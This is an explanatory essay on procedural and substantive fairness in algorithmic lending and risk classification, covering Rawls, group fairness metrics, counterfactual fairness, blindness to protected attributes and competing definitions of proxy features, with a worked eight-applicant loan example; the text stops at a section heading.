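# Procedural and substantive fairness in algorithmic classification: what it means for a protected attribute not to affect a decision

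## Fair procedures, fair outcomes and the tools for telling them apart

Procedural fairness and substantive fairness are two standards for judging decisions about who gets a loan, a job, a university place or bail. Procedural fairness concerns how the decision-maker reached the decision, while substantive fairness concerns who ended up with the benefits and burdens. The distinction is much older than computers, but it has become more pressing since lenders, employers and courts began handing such decisions, or parts of them, to software that predicts how a person will behave. Many legal systems forbid basing certain decisions on protected attributes such as race or sex, and organisations that use predictive software generally say they comply.

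Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant and tells her that race played no part. The bank might mean that its software never received her race, or that the software would also have refused a white applicant with the same file. It might also mean that the software would have refused this same woman had she been white, allowing for whatever else in her file would then have been different. One of these claims can be true while another is false, because a file records income, address and employment, and race may have affected all of them. A course text called *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes the idea that a model cannot discriminate by race if it cannot see race as a "folk theory" that is easy to check but hard to defend. Even if the bank's statement is true in all three senses, whether the refusal was fair remains open, because a critic can object to how loans are distributed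 without supposing that any person or program took account of race.

### Rawls on procedures and their results

How far a fair procedure can justify its result depends on whether the right result can be identified independently of the procedure. The American philosopher John Rawls drew a threefold distinction on this basis, which most later writers use. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) starts with the example of several people sharing a cake, where the fair division is an equal one. If one person cuts the cake and takes the last piece, he will cut it equally, because any unevenness would leave him with the smallest slice. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice, because a standard of fairness exists before and independently of the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it. He assumes that the cutter can cut accurately and wants as much cake as he can get, and he thinks that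 perfect procedural justice is rarely, if ever, found in cases of much practical interest.

A criminal trial is Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice. Again there is an independent standard, since the court ought to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no set of rules can guarantee that result. A court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent man, in which case the injustice comes from an unlucky combination of circumstances rather than from anyone's fault.

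Gambling illustrates pure procedural justice, where there is no independent standard for judging the outcome. If people bet voluntarily, nobody cheats and each bet has an expected gain of zero, then any final distribution of cash is fair. Rawls attaches two conditions. First, the gamblers must actually have made the bets. Some series of fair bets could have produced nearly any distribution, so that possibility alone doesn't make a distribution fair. Second, the circumstances in which they began betting must have been fair. This second condition becomes very demanding when Rawls applies the idea to income and wealth, because the required procedure can exist only where the constitution and the economic and social institutions are just.

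According to *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in the Cambridge Rawls Lexicon, the procedures in the cake and trial examples are just because of the results they produce. In a lottery, which the entry uses in place of the book's betting example, the results are just because of the procedure that produced them.

Lending resembles the trial if the right result is that credit goes to those who would repay and to nobody else. A bank can aim at that result, but it will refuse some people who would have repaid and lend to some who will not. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, takes this view of predictive scoring in general, and holds that a scoring practice must be justified in its distribution of burdens as well as in its procedure. A bank that calls a refusal fair merely because it followed its own rule correctly is instead treating lending as pure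 procedural justice, so Rawls's condition about the background applies. Applicants acquired their incomes and addresses in a particular society, and if the institutions of that society are unjust, following the rule correctly does not make the results fair.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, build on this part of Rawls. They treat automated decision-making as a small-scale social institution and apply his principles to the process that generates the data: people of equal talent and willingness should have equal prospects, and inequalities should be arranged to benefit the least advantaged most. This stretches Rawls, who was writing about the basic structure of a whole society rather than one lender's software, but it keeps his point that examining the decision alone is not enough.

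### Rights in the process and grounds of the decision

"Procedural" has two meanings in this literature, and writers slide between them.

In law and organisational psychology, procedural fairness mostly refers to what people going through a process are owed: a hearing, reasons, consistent treatment and a way to have mistakes corrected. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker began the psychological research in 1975 with a series of studies of legal disputes. According to Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, they recognised that disputants judge the courtroom procedure as well as the verdict, and argued that people see a procedure as fair when they can voice their concerns in the hope of influencing the decision. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, separate two kinds of input in Thibaut and Walker's definition: process control, the chance to present evidence beforehand,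 and decision control, a say in the decision itself. Gerald Leventhal extended the idea from courtrooms to the allocation of resources in 1980. His rules for a fair procedure include consistency, the suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability and ethicality.

People do seem to distinguish the fairness of a procedure from the fairness of its result. In a 1986 study that Colquitt describes, managers named factors that had made a performance evaluation especially fair or unfair, and a second sample of managers rated how important each factor was. The ratings fell into two clusters. One included soliciting input, applying standards consistently and being able to challenge the evaluation, while the other included ratings that matched performance and recommendations for a raise. Recent work on algorithms uses the same vocabulary. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) treats procedural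 justice as the transparency, consistency and impartiality of the process, and puts explanations and respectful treatment in a separate category.

All of this research concerns what people perceive as fair, so it cannot show that a decision rests on acceptable reasons. A bank could hear an applicant out, explain its refusal courteously and offer an appeal, and still require a higher income from Black applicants than from white ones.

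Machine-learning researchers who write about procedural fairness usually mean the fairness of the reasons for a decision. In an influential 2018 definition, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues equate a model's process fairness with the fraction of users who consider it fair to use every one of its input features. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, call this use of the term "narrow and misguided". They point out that procedural justice in law concerns the system around the algorithm, especially whether people can contest its decisions and whether anyone exercised due diligence.

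They are right about the legal term, but a right to contest a decision does not settle what would count as a good objection. An applicant who appeals because race affected her refusal, and whoever hears the appeal, still need an account of what "affected" means. American constitutional law draws a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, questions about whether a person is treated as well as others fall largely under the equal protection clause, and questions about whether she is treated as she should be, regardless of others, under the due process clause. The bank's statement about race concerns the grounds for its decision, and "procedural fairness" in what follows mainly means the fairness of such grounds.

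The grounds for a decision include how a model uses its inputs as well as which inputs it uses. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) objects that the 2018 definition ignores the logic by which the model turns features into a decision, and that a model that uses a sensitive feature does not necessarily decide unfairly. It proposes a definition based on whether the decision logic is consistent across individuals or groups. Results alone cannot establish such consistency. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that two models may produce identical distributions of predictions while evaluating different groups on entirely different criteria. For example, a lender could judge men by income and women by marital status, yet approve 60 per cent of each. An auditor who looked only at approval rates would not detect the different criteria.

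Researchers draw the line between procedural and outcome fairness in different places. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) follows the common usage, contrasting the fairness of the process with the fairness of outcomes. Tang and colleagues reserve "procedural" for the process that generates the data. Hinsch applies it to the statistical condition that a model's predictions be equally reliable in every demographic group, which many others would classify as outcome fairness. Because the labels vary, readers have to check what a criterion compares to know what it requires.

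### Formal and substantive equality

In theories of equality, formal equality is the principle, usually traced to Aristotle, that like cases deserve like treatment. A machine can satisfy it very easily. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a system that fines every speeding driver according to the same rule. It will not favour a politician, but it also will not make an exception for someone rushing to a sick relative in hospital. The principle does not determine whether these two drivers are like cases. The chapter cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, for whom justice has a constant part, "Treat like cases alike", and a varying part, the criterion that determines which cases are alike for a given purpose. Most disagreements about a protected attribute are about this criterion.

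Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, describes formal equality in practice as a "fair contest" that judges everyone by the same standard, based on their characteristics at the time of the decision. His example is a college that admits students only on grades and test scores. If the college measures these accurately and treats similarly qualified applicants similarly, it fully satisfies formal equality. It also perpetuates racial inequality, because educational opportunities differ by race.

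Substantive equality starts from that inequality. Its defenders look for social hierarchies in which some groups dominate others, and ask whether a practice sustains or weakens them. Among these defenders, Green relies on the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Green associates formal equality with the American law of disparate treatment, which covers decisions made because of a protected attribute, and substantive equality, in part, with disparate impact, which covers neutral practices that disadvantage one group more than others.

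Substantive equality requires more than substantive fairness, if the latter means fair results from a given set of decisions. Green classes even a comparison of error rates between groups as "formal algorithmic fairness", because it is still confined to one decision point. He would reduce the disparities that people bring to the decision and make the consequences less severe for those it goes against. Someone who compares results can therefore call an algorithm substantively fair while Green calls it only formally fair, even if they agree on the facts.

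### Eight loan applicants

These ideas can be applied exactly to a small invented example involving classifiers. A classifier is any rule that takes in facts about a case and returns one of a fixed set of labels, which here are "approve" and "refuse". Many real classifiers compute a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and compare it with a threshold. The classifiers in the example compare income directly with a threshold.

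Each applicant belongs to one of two groups. The letter A stands for the protected attribute, with A = 1 for the disadvantaged group and A = 0 for the other. U stands for everything else that bears on a person's income, such as training, health and luck, rolled into one number that is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The four values are equally likely in both groups. Annual income, in thousands, is then

Income = 40 + 10U − 10A.

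Belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers a person's income by 10,000 a year, whatever their U, for example because employers underpay that group. Applicants repay their loans exactly when their income is at least 50.

The lender considers two rules. Rule 1 approves an applicant when income is at least 50. Rule 2 first adds 10,000 to the income of anyone in the disadvantaged group, so it approves when income + 10A is at least 50. There are eight applicants, one for each combination of A and U. The number in each label below is the applicant's U.

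| Applicant | A | U | Income (thousands) | Would repay | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | no | refuse | refuse |
| P1 | 0 | 1 | 50 | yes | approve | approve |
| P2 | 0 | 2 | 60 | yes | approve | approve |
| P3 | 0 | 3 | 70 | yes | approve | approve |
| Q0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | no | refuse | refuse |
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | no | refuse | approve |
| Q2 | 1 | 2 | 50 | yes | approve | approve |
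| Q3 | 1 | 3 | 60 | yes | approve | approve |

The rules give different decisions only for Q1. Rule 2 requires A, which Rule 1 never uses. The example makes the lender's task easier than it would be in practice, because income predicts repayment perfectly and the table records whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real bank never finds out.

### Causal models, interventions and twins

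The income equation and the repayment rule together form a structural causal model. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines such a model by three components: background variables that nothing else in the model causes, observable variables, and a function for each observable variable that gives its value from its direct causes and the background variables. In the loan example, U is the background variable, A and U cause income, and income causes repayment.

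Unlike ordinary algebraic equations, these equations have a direction. One could correctly rearrange the income equation to give A in terms of income and U, but raising a person's pay does not change her group. The direction becomes clear when we intervene on a variable, which means replacing its equation with a fixed value, as an experimenter does when assigning a treatment. Setting a variable to a value can support different conclusions from observing that value. If the lender observes that an applicant earns 70, it can infer that the applicant is P3 and so belongs to the advantaged group. If a benefactor instead topped up every applicant's income to exactly 70, all eight would repay, and the lender could no longer infer anyone's group from their income.

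With a full set of equations, one can also ask what would have happened to a particular person. Kusner and colleagues describe the calculation in three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction. Q1, for example, belongs to the disadvantaged group and earns 40.

1. Abduction: work back from what is known to the background factor. An income of 40 with A = 1 is possible only if U = 1.
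2. Action: replace A = 1 with A = 0 and leave U alone.
3. Prediction: run the equations again. Income comes out at 50, and the applicant repays.

This calculation describes Q1's counterfactual twin, who is the same individual, with the same background factor, as the model represents them in the other group. The twin has the same figures as P1, a separate applicant, because the two share a value of U. Under counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, an individual and their twin must get the same decision.

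Q1's twin is easy to confuse with Q1's look-alike in the other group, P0, who has the same income of 40. Comparing Q1 with P0 changes the group but keeps the file the same, whereas comparing Q1 with the twin keeps the person's background the same and lets the file change along with the group. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) has a similar case, a 27-year-old man with a 60 per cent probability of getting a loan. Changing only the entry for gender does not show whether the probability would still be 60 per cent had he been a woman, since gender influences other entries in the record, directly and indirectly.

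The calculation is much less reliable outside an invented example. An applicant's income, address and employment rarely determine the background factors exactly, so the first step gives a range of values with associated probabilities rather than a single number. Someone also has to specify the equations, which Kusner and colleagues themselves call "a strong assumption".

### Comparing groups

Group fairness criteria compare rates between groups, and one can compute them from a table of decisions and results without a causal model. Here D = 1 means that the lender approves an applicant, and Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay. A different, hypothetical lender has 100 applicants from one group, of whom 80 would repay and 20 would default. It approves 60, and 6 of those default.

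Demographic parity requires equal rates of approval: P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1), where the bar means "among those with". The imaginary lender approves 60 per cent of one group, so it must approve 60 per cent of the other too, regardless of how many people in each group would repay.

Equalised odds takes repayment into account by comparing error rates across groups, with the two kinds of error counted separately. The lecture notes for *CS 294*, a university course on fairness in machine learning, explain that if only the total number of errors mattered, a decision-maker could make up for rejecting qualified women by accepting unqualified men. The false positive rate is the share of applicants approved among those who would default, P(D = 1 | Y = 0). For the imaginary lender that is 6 out of 20, or 30 per cent. The false negative rate is the share refused among those who would repay,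 P(D = 0 | Y = 1), which is 26 out of 80, or 32.5 per cent. Equalised odds holds when each rate is the same across groups. A weaker criterion, equality of opportunity, requires only that an equal share of those who would repay get the loan in each group.

Predictive parity instead starts from the decision. It requires that the share of approved applicants who repay be the same in each group: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 1). Here, 54 of the 60 approved applicants repay, or 90 per cent. Kusner and colleagues add the matching condition for applicants the lender refused.

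"Positive" is easy to misread in these definitions because its meaning varies. In lending it normally refers to approval, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. In criminal justice, and in Hinsch's article, it refers to the adverse label, so a false positive is a person wrongly marked as a risk. The false positive rate therefore measures undeserved benefits in the first case and undeserved harms in the second.

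The denominator of the false positive rate can also cause confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry wrongly defines the rate as a share of the people whom the algorithm predicts to have the trait, when it should be a share of the people who do not have it. For the imaginary lender, the entry's definition gives 6 out of 60, or 10 per cent, instead of 6 out of 20, or 30 per cent. The statistic the entry describes is called the false discovery rate. Hinsch sets out the two formulas side by side.

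The slip matters because the false discovery rate is 100 per cent minus the share of positive predictions that are correct, so two groups with equal shares also have equal false discovery rates. On the entry's wording, the best-known dispute in the field could hardly have arisen. It concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica looked at defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had no new arrest within two years. Green reports that the Black defendants in this group were 1.9 times as likely as the white ones to have been labelled "high risk". The program's maker and several academics replied that the label meant about the same probability of reoffending for both races. Both sides' figures were correct, but ProPublica had divided by the number of people who did not reoffend, while the program's defenders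 had divided by the number labelled high risk.

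## Leaving the protected attribute and its proxies out of the decision

Blindness, also called fairness through unawareness, is the rule that a classifier must not take the protected attribute as an input. It is the simplest way to keep race or sex from affecting a decision, but researchers mostly reject it. The usual reason is that a learning program can in effect rebuild the missing attribute from the remaining data (Tschantz, 2022, *What is Proxy Discrimination?*). The objection is serious, but blindness is more defensible than its reputation suggests.

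An auditor can check blindness by reading the list of inputs, without drawing up a causal model, guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid, or finding out which applicants belong to which group. The lender can also state its criteria in advance. Under Rule 1 in the loan example, two people with the same income always get the same answer. Rule 2 refuses P0 and approves Q1, although both earn 40 and neither would repay, so P0 can fairly object that the lender would have approved the same application from a member of the other group. With a blind rule, the lender doesn't have to answer that objection, which would require explaining what the disadvantaged group is owed, why the right sum is 10,000, and why a bank should make up for what employers did.

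Blindness also protects people from accurate generalisations. Suppose the lender knew only each applicant's group. Three in four of the advantaged group would repay but only two in four of the disadvantaged group, so a profit-seeking lender would favour the advantaged group. Q2 and Q3, who would repay, would lose out because others in their group, Q0 and Q1, would default. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, stresses that legal and moral norms restrict the use of race and sex even where these attributes help to predict something a bank or employer has good reason to care about. A ban that applied only where race was irrelevant would achieve very little, because a program built for accuracy would not rely on an irrelevant input anyway.

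Rule 1 is blind and makes no mistakes about repayment, yet it approves 75 per cent of the advantaged group and 50 per cent of the disadvantaged group. The whole gap comes from the 10,000 a year that members of the disadvantaged group lose in pay. A defender of blindness will blame their employers, and a lender that chose income because it kept the disadvantaged group out could do the same. An auditor who checked only whether A was on the list of inputs could not tell that lender from one that chose income for another reason.

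### Asking people which features are fair to use

Under blindness, each feature is either forbidden or permitted, but people's objections to features don't divide so neatly. Many would think it unfair to set a defendant's bail by his father's criminal record, though that record is neither race nor sex. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) based a measure of procedural fairness on such objections. They suggest that people consider whether the person chose what the feature records, whether anyone can assess it reliably, whether using it invades privacy, and whether it is causally relevant. Datasets seldom contain the answers to these questions, so the researchers asked people directly.

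Their main case was predicting reoffending, using nine features from the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute. They asked 200 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, three questions about each feature: whether it was fair to use it, whether it was fair if it made the prediction more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made one group, such as African Americans, more likely than another to be falsely predicted to be high risk. The researchers deliberately left "fair" undefined. *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), an earlier version of the work with 100 workers, gives exact figures. Some of them appear below, as the percentage of workers who called each feature fair.

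| Feature | With no further information | If it improves accuracy | If it increases racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95 | 93 | 83 |
| Description of the charge | 86 | 92 | 71 |
| Juvenile felonies | 74 | 80 | 61 |
| Age | 44 | 61 | 32 |
| Gender | 26 | 55 | 24 |
| Race | 21 | 42 | 17 |

The protected attributes rank last, as supporters of blindness would hope. Yet a small majority accepted the use of gender when they supposed that it made the prediction more accurate, so most respondents would not have insisted on blindness to sex. Proxies don't seem to be people's main worry either. In a talk on the 2018 paper, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues reported that relevance was the most common reason for such judgements, and that the belief that a sensitive attribute had caused the feature was among the least common.

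The answers to the first question yield a score for a whole classifier. If U is everyone in the survey and U_f is the set of people who think feature f fair, then

process fairness = |people who belong to U_f for every feature f in the classifier| / |U|.

This measure is stricter than averaging approval across features. If ten people judge five features, and each feature has two objectors and nobody objects twice, then every feature has 80 per cent approval. But a classifier that uses all five features gets a score of zero, because each person objects to one of them. Adding a feature can never raise the score. The measure has two other versions. One uses people's second answer for any feature that raises accuracy, and the other uses their third answer for any feature that widens the gap in errors between groups.

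The researchers trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible subsets of nine features. In the 2016 results, the most accurate classifier was right 68.06 per cent of the time and had a process fairness of 0.12. The fairest classifier that used any features used only prior offences, and it had a process fairness of 0.95 and an accuracy of 63.04 per cent. A classifier with no features was right 55.56 per cent of the time, so the fairest set lost about two fifths of the accuracy that the most accurate set gained over that baseline. Age accounts for much of the tension between fairness and accuracy. In the 2018 paper, accuracy rises sharply once the permitted level of unfairness is high enough to include age, and the best set of features then combines age with prior offences and drops the details of the charge.

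Outcome fairness required much less sacrifice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured it by adding the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants to the gap in false negative rates. Classifiers with high process fairness also had small gaps, both in this dataset and in a second one, which recorded police stops in New York. But many classifiers with small gaps used features that most people thought unfair. The researchers attribute the pattern to the low correlation between race and the widely accepted features in these two datasets, and they warn that other datasets may differ. The pattern also follows partly from how the two measures are calculated. A classifier with no features would be useless to a court, but it is perfectly fair by both measures because it has no inputs to object to and gives everyone the same decision, which leaves no gap in error rates.

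The measure records what a particular group of people finds acceptable, and groups disagree. Very conservative respondents rated the features as fairer than very liberal respondents did, and liberals lowered their ratings more when a feature increased disparity. A follow-up, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), investigates how people make these judgements. A more basic problem is that the survey presents features one at a time. Respondents can say whether it is fair to use a postcode or an occupation, but they cannot see what a program could infer by combining them.

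### How a deleted attribute survives

Researchers call this problem redundant encoding. Other features also contain the information in the protected attribute, so deleting the attribute leaves that information in the data. A single feature, such as a first name on a CV, may be enough to infer the attribute, or it may take a combination of features that each seem unrelated to it.

One can measure redundant encoding by training a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from everything else in the file. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues did this for several standard datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). They report the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen member of the group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.93 for gender in Adult, a set of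 American census records, and above 0.99 for patients' sex in a collection of chest X-rays. It was only 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data, so the strength of the encoding has to be measured case by case.

The same researchers then showed that a model can use the encoding to disadvantage women even when it does not receive gender. The usual task with the Adult data is to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars. They relabelled high-earning women in the training data as low earners, trained a model without gender, and tested it on correct data. When the training labels were correct, the model identified high-earning men more often than high-earning women by 8 percentage points. The gap grew to 21 points when the researchers relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women, and to 55 when they relabelled all of them.

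In the COMPAS data, the same tampering against Black defendants left the gap roughly unchanged, at 17 points before and 15 after. The model could not distinguish the groups well enough to confine the effect of the false labels to Black defendants, so the labels harmed white defendants too. To check that the encoding was responsible, Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with gender from the Adult data, one by one. The weaker the remaining proxies were, the less the false labels widened the gap.

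This is strong evidence that blindness fails where past decisions were biased and the file contains a lot of information about each person. But a feature is not necessarily suspect because it carries group information. Income carries some in the loan example, and Rule 1 uses it because it predicts repayment perfectly within each group. To object to only some of these features, we need to know what a proxy is.

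### What makes a feature a proxy

Tschantz breaks the competing definitions into elements. A feature has capacity if someone could recover the protected attribute from it. There is proxy use if the feature helps determine the decision, and impact if the decisions are associated with the attribute. All three can occur together by coincidence, because the impact may come from another part of the model. A further element is therefore whether the capacity induces the use, meaning that the model relies on the feature because the feature reveals the attribute.

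Under the loosest definition, a proxy is any feature that correlates with membership in the protected group. Nearly every feature qualifies, and whether a given one does depends on the population. A feature might be uncorrelated with race across the world, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and correlated again in Atlanta. The definition also covers features that nobody should object to using. Tschantz imagines a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, used to predict who will develop sickle-cell anaemia. The result correlates with race, but it would be odd to say that a doctor who relies on it is using race by proxy. One stricter variant requires that the feature and the attribute each predict the other. Under this variant, a sex-segregated locker room is a proxy for sex, but a person's locker number is not, because it can't be predicted from the person's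 sex.

The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz call a feature a proxy when it predicts the outcome only through its connection with the protected attribute. Hellman gives the example of a life insurer that is not allowed to use genetic information, but whose software considers membership in a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. Membership predicts claims because members tend to carry the gene, so among carriers it would not improve the prediction. Hellman points out that this definition does not count postcodes as proxies for race, because a postcode also reflects wealth and income and would help predict repayment even among applicants of the same race.

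A practical way to check whether a feature is serving as a proxy for the protected attribute is to fit the model twice, once without the attribute and once with it. If the model relies on the feature much less when the attribute is included, the feature was probably a proxy. Tschantz warns that this check can mislead when two inputs are near duplicates, because some methods split the weight between them, which makes either one look like a proxy for the other.

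Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, objects that any definition of this kind depends on the task, so the same feature could be a proxy in one model and not in another. That is inconvenient for a compliance department with thousands of features to review, but it is a weaker objection to the concept, because whether a feature stands in for an attribute seems to depend on what someone is using it to find out. For example, a gym could use which locker room a customer uses to predict which exit they will want to leave by. The locker room reveals the customer's sex, but it is hard to see any sex discrimination in the prediction.

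Niki Kilbertus and colleagues give a causal definition that counts a feature as a possible proxy if the protected attribute is upstream of it in a causal model. Path-specific criteria address the separate question of which causal paths from the attribute to the decision are objectionable. The definition excludes some cases that most people would call proxies. In Tschantz's example, an employer that wants to avoid workers with high medical costs asks applicants to collect shopping carts. Good health causes both willingness to collect carts and low medical costs, but neither of these causes the other.

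Hilde Weerts and colleagues focus on capacity, which they define as the extent to which someone can recreate the protected attribute from the feature. They distinguish simple proxies, where one feature is enough to do this, from complex proxies, which combine several features. Capacity is a matter of degree and can be measured without data on outcomes, which makes it attractive for screening, but it does not show why the model uses the feature.

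Hellman adds two families of definition that do not rest on statistics. Historical accounts treat a feature as a proxy when past discrimination explains why it is connected with the group or why it picks out the people it does. They cover postcodes in segregated cities, but not membership of a Facebook group for people with a genetic disease, because such a group might form in a society that had never mistreated them. Intentional accounts treat a feature as a proxy only if somebody chose it in order to select by the attribute. American constitutional law takes this approach, which implies that software trained only for accuracy hardly ever uses proxies.

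Applied to income in the loan example, the definitions disagree.

| Account of a proxy | Is income a proxy for the group? |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Yes: average income is 55 in one group and 45 in the other |
| Each predicts the other | Not exactly: incomes of 40, 50 and 60 occur in both groups |
| Predicts only through the group | No: within each group, income still separates those who repay from those who default |
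| Causal | Yes: group membership lowers income |
| Capacity | In part: incomes of 30 and 70 reveal the group and the others do not |
| Historical | Yes, if the lower pay results from discrimination |
| Intentional | No, provided the lender chose income to predict repayment |

Tschantz doubts that anyone will find the correct definition of proxy discrimination. He thinks researchers who try to detect and eliminate it as such must either adopt an artificially narrow definition or "disallow almost all classification". He would keep the term for a cluster of worries that become more pressing as more of the elements are present and as the stakes rise.

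### When a proxy should count as the attribute itself

Hellman thinks the search for a definition has gone wrong because it treats the question as one about what a word means. All three families of definition describe ways people use "proxy", and she sees no standard for choosing among them as descriptions. She suggests that people who feel the Facebook group is a proxy are answering a different question, which is whether the insurer should be judged as though it had used the genetic information itself. She calls a feature a normative proxy when its use should be judged in this way. Using such a feature needs as strong a justification as using the protected attribute would, but it is not necessarily wrong.

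Hellman compares proxies in discrimination to proxies in voting. A club member who cannot attend a meeting may appoint another member to vote as her proxy. Suppose the club's rules let the president choose who casts the absent member's vote. That person would be a proxy under the rules, but he should not count as standing in for her, because a vote is supposed to express the voter's own choice. Whether someone is a proper proxy voter therefore depends on the purpose of voting. Hellman argues that, similarly, whether a feature is a proxy in discrimination depends on what discrimination is and why certain attributes are protected.

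People disagree about both. On one view of discrimination, a decision-maker discriminates by race only if race is among their own reasons. On another, it is enough that race caused the treatment, as when a manager who sincerely rejects racial preferences unconsciously marks down a Black applicant's CV. On the first view, software is almost incapable of discriminating by proxy, because it has no reasons of its own. The second view includes all three families but still excludes any feature with no causal connection to the attribute.

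Hellman takes the causal view. She holds that some attributes are protected because treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to express contempt for them, in a way that sorting them by the first letter of their surname is not. A feature is a normative proxy for a protected attribute if the attribute accounts for the feature's effect on the decision and using the feature expresses much the same thing as using the attribute. She considers software that marks down job applicants who attended Wellesley, an American women's college. Because Wellesley is widely known as a women's college, excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women, so having attended it is a normative proxy for sex. On her view, a university that favours applicants whose parents did not attend college is not using a normative proxy for race, even if it hopes to admit more Black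 and Latino students by doing so. Postcodes in lending fall between these two cases. She thinks the history of redlining, in which lenders refused whole neighbourhoods, matters because people still associate such exclusions with race, not because of the past injustice in itself.

Hellman's argument that the question is a moral one does not depend on these verdicts, and it is more persuasive than they are. It explains why examples have never settled the dispute over definitions, since each example relies on a judgement about how to treat the case. The expressive view, which she states but does not defend in this paper, has an awkward consequence for machine learning. A program may reconstruct race from forty details of a person's spending, none of which has any social meaning. Nobody would read contempt into the combination, so it would apparently not be a normative proxy, however accurately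 it picked out Black applicants. Some writers accept something close to this. Tschantz reports that Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole hesitate to condemn covert proxies because these do not reinforce hostile attitudes as open discrimination does, though they add that someone will eventually notice. Others reply that employers should not do indirectly what they may not do directly. Hellman attributes a more radical position to the philosopher Lily Hu, that some of the correlated traits are part of what race is and so do not stand in for it.

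### A lender's test for capacity

Lenders have to decide which features to use even though philosophers still disagree. According to Sharma, they often sort features into green, yellow and red lists using judgement and improvised statistics, without a clear threshold from regulators. Sharma proposes a test based on capacity. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods. The experiments use only synthetic and public data.

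The test divides the values of a feature into regions, such as bands of income, and finds the share of people in each region who belong to a given group. If the share in any region reaches a threshold T, the feature is a proxy for that group. One region is enough because a flexible model can learn to treat the people in that region differently, even if the feature doesn't help predict whether anyone else belongs to the group.

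The threshold depends on the group's base rate π, its share of the whole population. Suppose a lender used 95 per cent for every group. For a group that makes up half the population, a region would reach that figure if its values were 19 times as common among members as among non-members. For a group that makes up 3 per cent, they would have to be about 614 times as common. A single cut-off would thus protect small groups much less than large ones. Sharma instead fixes the strength of evidence, B, which is this ratio of how common the values are inside and outside the group. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership within a region equal B times the odds in the whole population:

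T / (1 − T) = B × π / (1 − π).

Solving for T gives

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19, T = 9.5 / (0.5 + 9.5) = 0.95 for a group that makes up half the population, and T = 0.57 / (0.97 + 0.57), or about 0.37, for a group that makes up 3 per cent. The test would therefore flag a feature for the rare group even if 63 per cent of the people in the revealing region were not members. This is sensible if the aim is to notice when a region singles out a small minority, but the flag no longer means that one could identify members with confidence.

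In the loan example the groups are equal in size, so T is 0.95 when B is 19. If each income is a separate region, the test flags income because everyone who earns 30 belongs to the disadvantaged group. If the lender uses two regions, incomes below 50 and incomes of 50 or more, the disadvantaged group makes up two thirds of the lower region and two fifths of the upper one, so income passes. Sharma acknowledges that the result depends on how the regions are chosen. With one region, the disadvantaged group's share is always the base rate, and with one person per region, it always reaches 100 per cent somewhere, so the practitioner has to choose a width in between and allow for chance.

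Searching for local pockets finds associations that averages miss. In one synthetic feature, where group membership jumped within a narrow band, the correlation with the group stayed at about 0.02 while the group's share of the most revealing region rose above 0.9. In the Adult data, the test identified "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" for being female. Mutual information, a common measure of overall association, ranked birth in the United States as more informative about being Asian or a Pacific Islander than birth in China, India or Vietnam, because far more people in the data were born in the United States.

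The choice of B is harder to defend. Sharma suggests that practitioners use as a reference point the strength of evidence in features they have already reviewed and accepted, such as credit scores, which differ between racial groups. This makes the test consistent with current practice, but it means the test cannot show that current practice is too permissive. Lenders also seldom know applicants' race, and usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. Sharma shows how to lower the threshold to allow for errors in the estimate, but the correction fails when the feature being tested was used to make the estimate, as with postcodes, a notorious proxy. Finally, the test examines features one at a time. Several features may each fall below T but together reveal the group, which is how redundant encoding usually works.

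Lenders normally drop a feature that fails such a review, and lose whatever it contributed to prediction. Sharma proposes adjusting the feature instead. A lender might, for example, cap the value for length of credit history, which can reveal age. The general method trains a program to add a correction to each person's value, calculated from the rest of the file, so that no region reveals the group so strongly. In Californian census data, having little schooling was a proxy for one small racial category when B was set at 3. One version of the adjustment cut the category's share in the most revealing region from 29 to 16 per cent, and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that deleting education would have lost.

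### Removing every proxy

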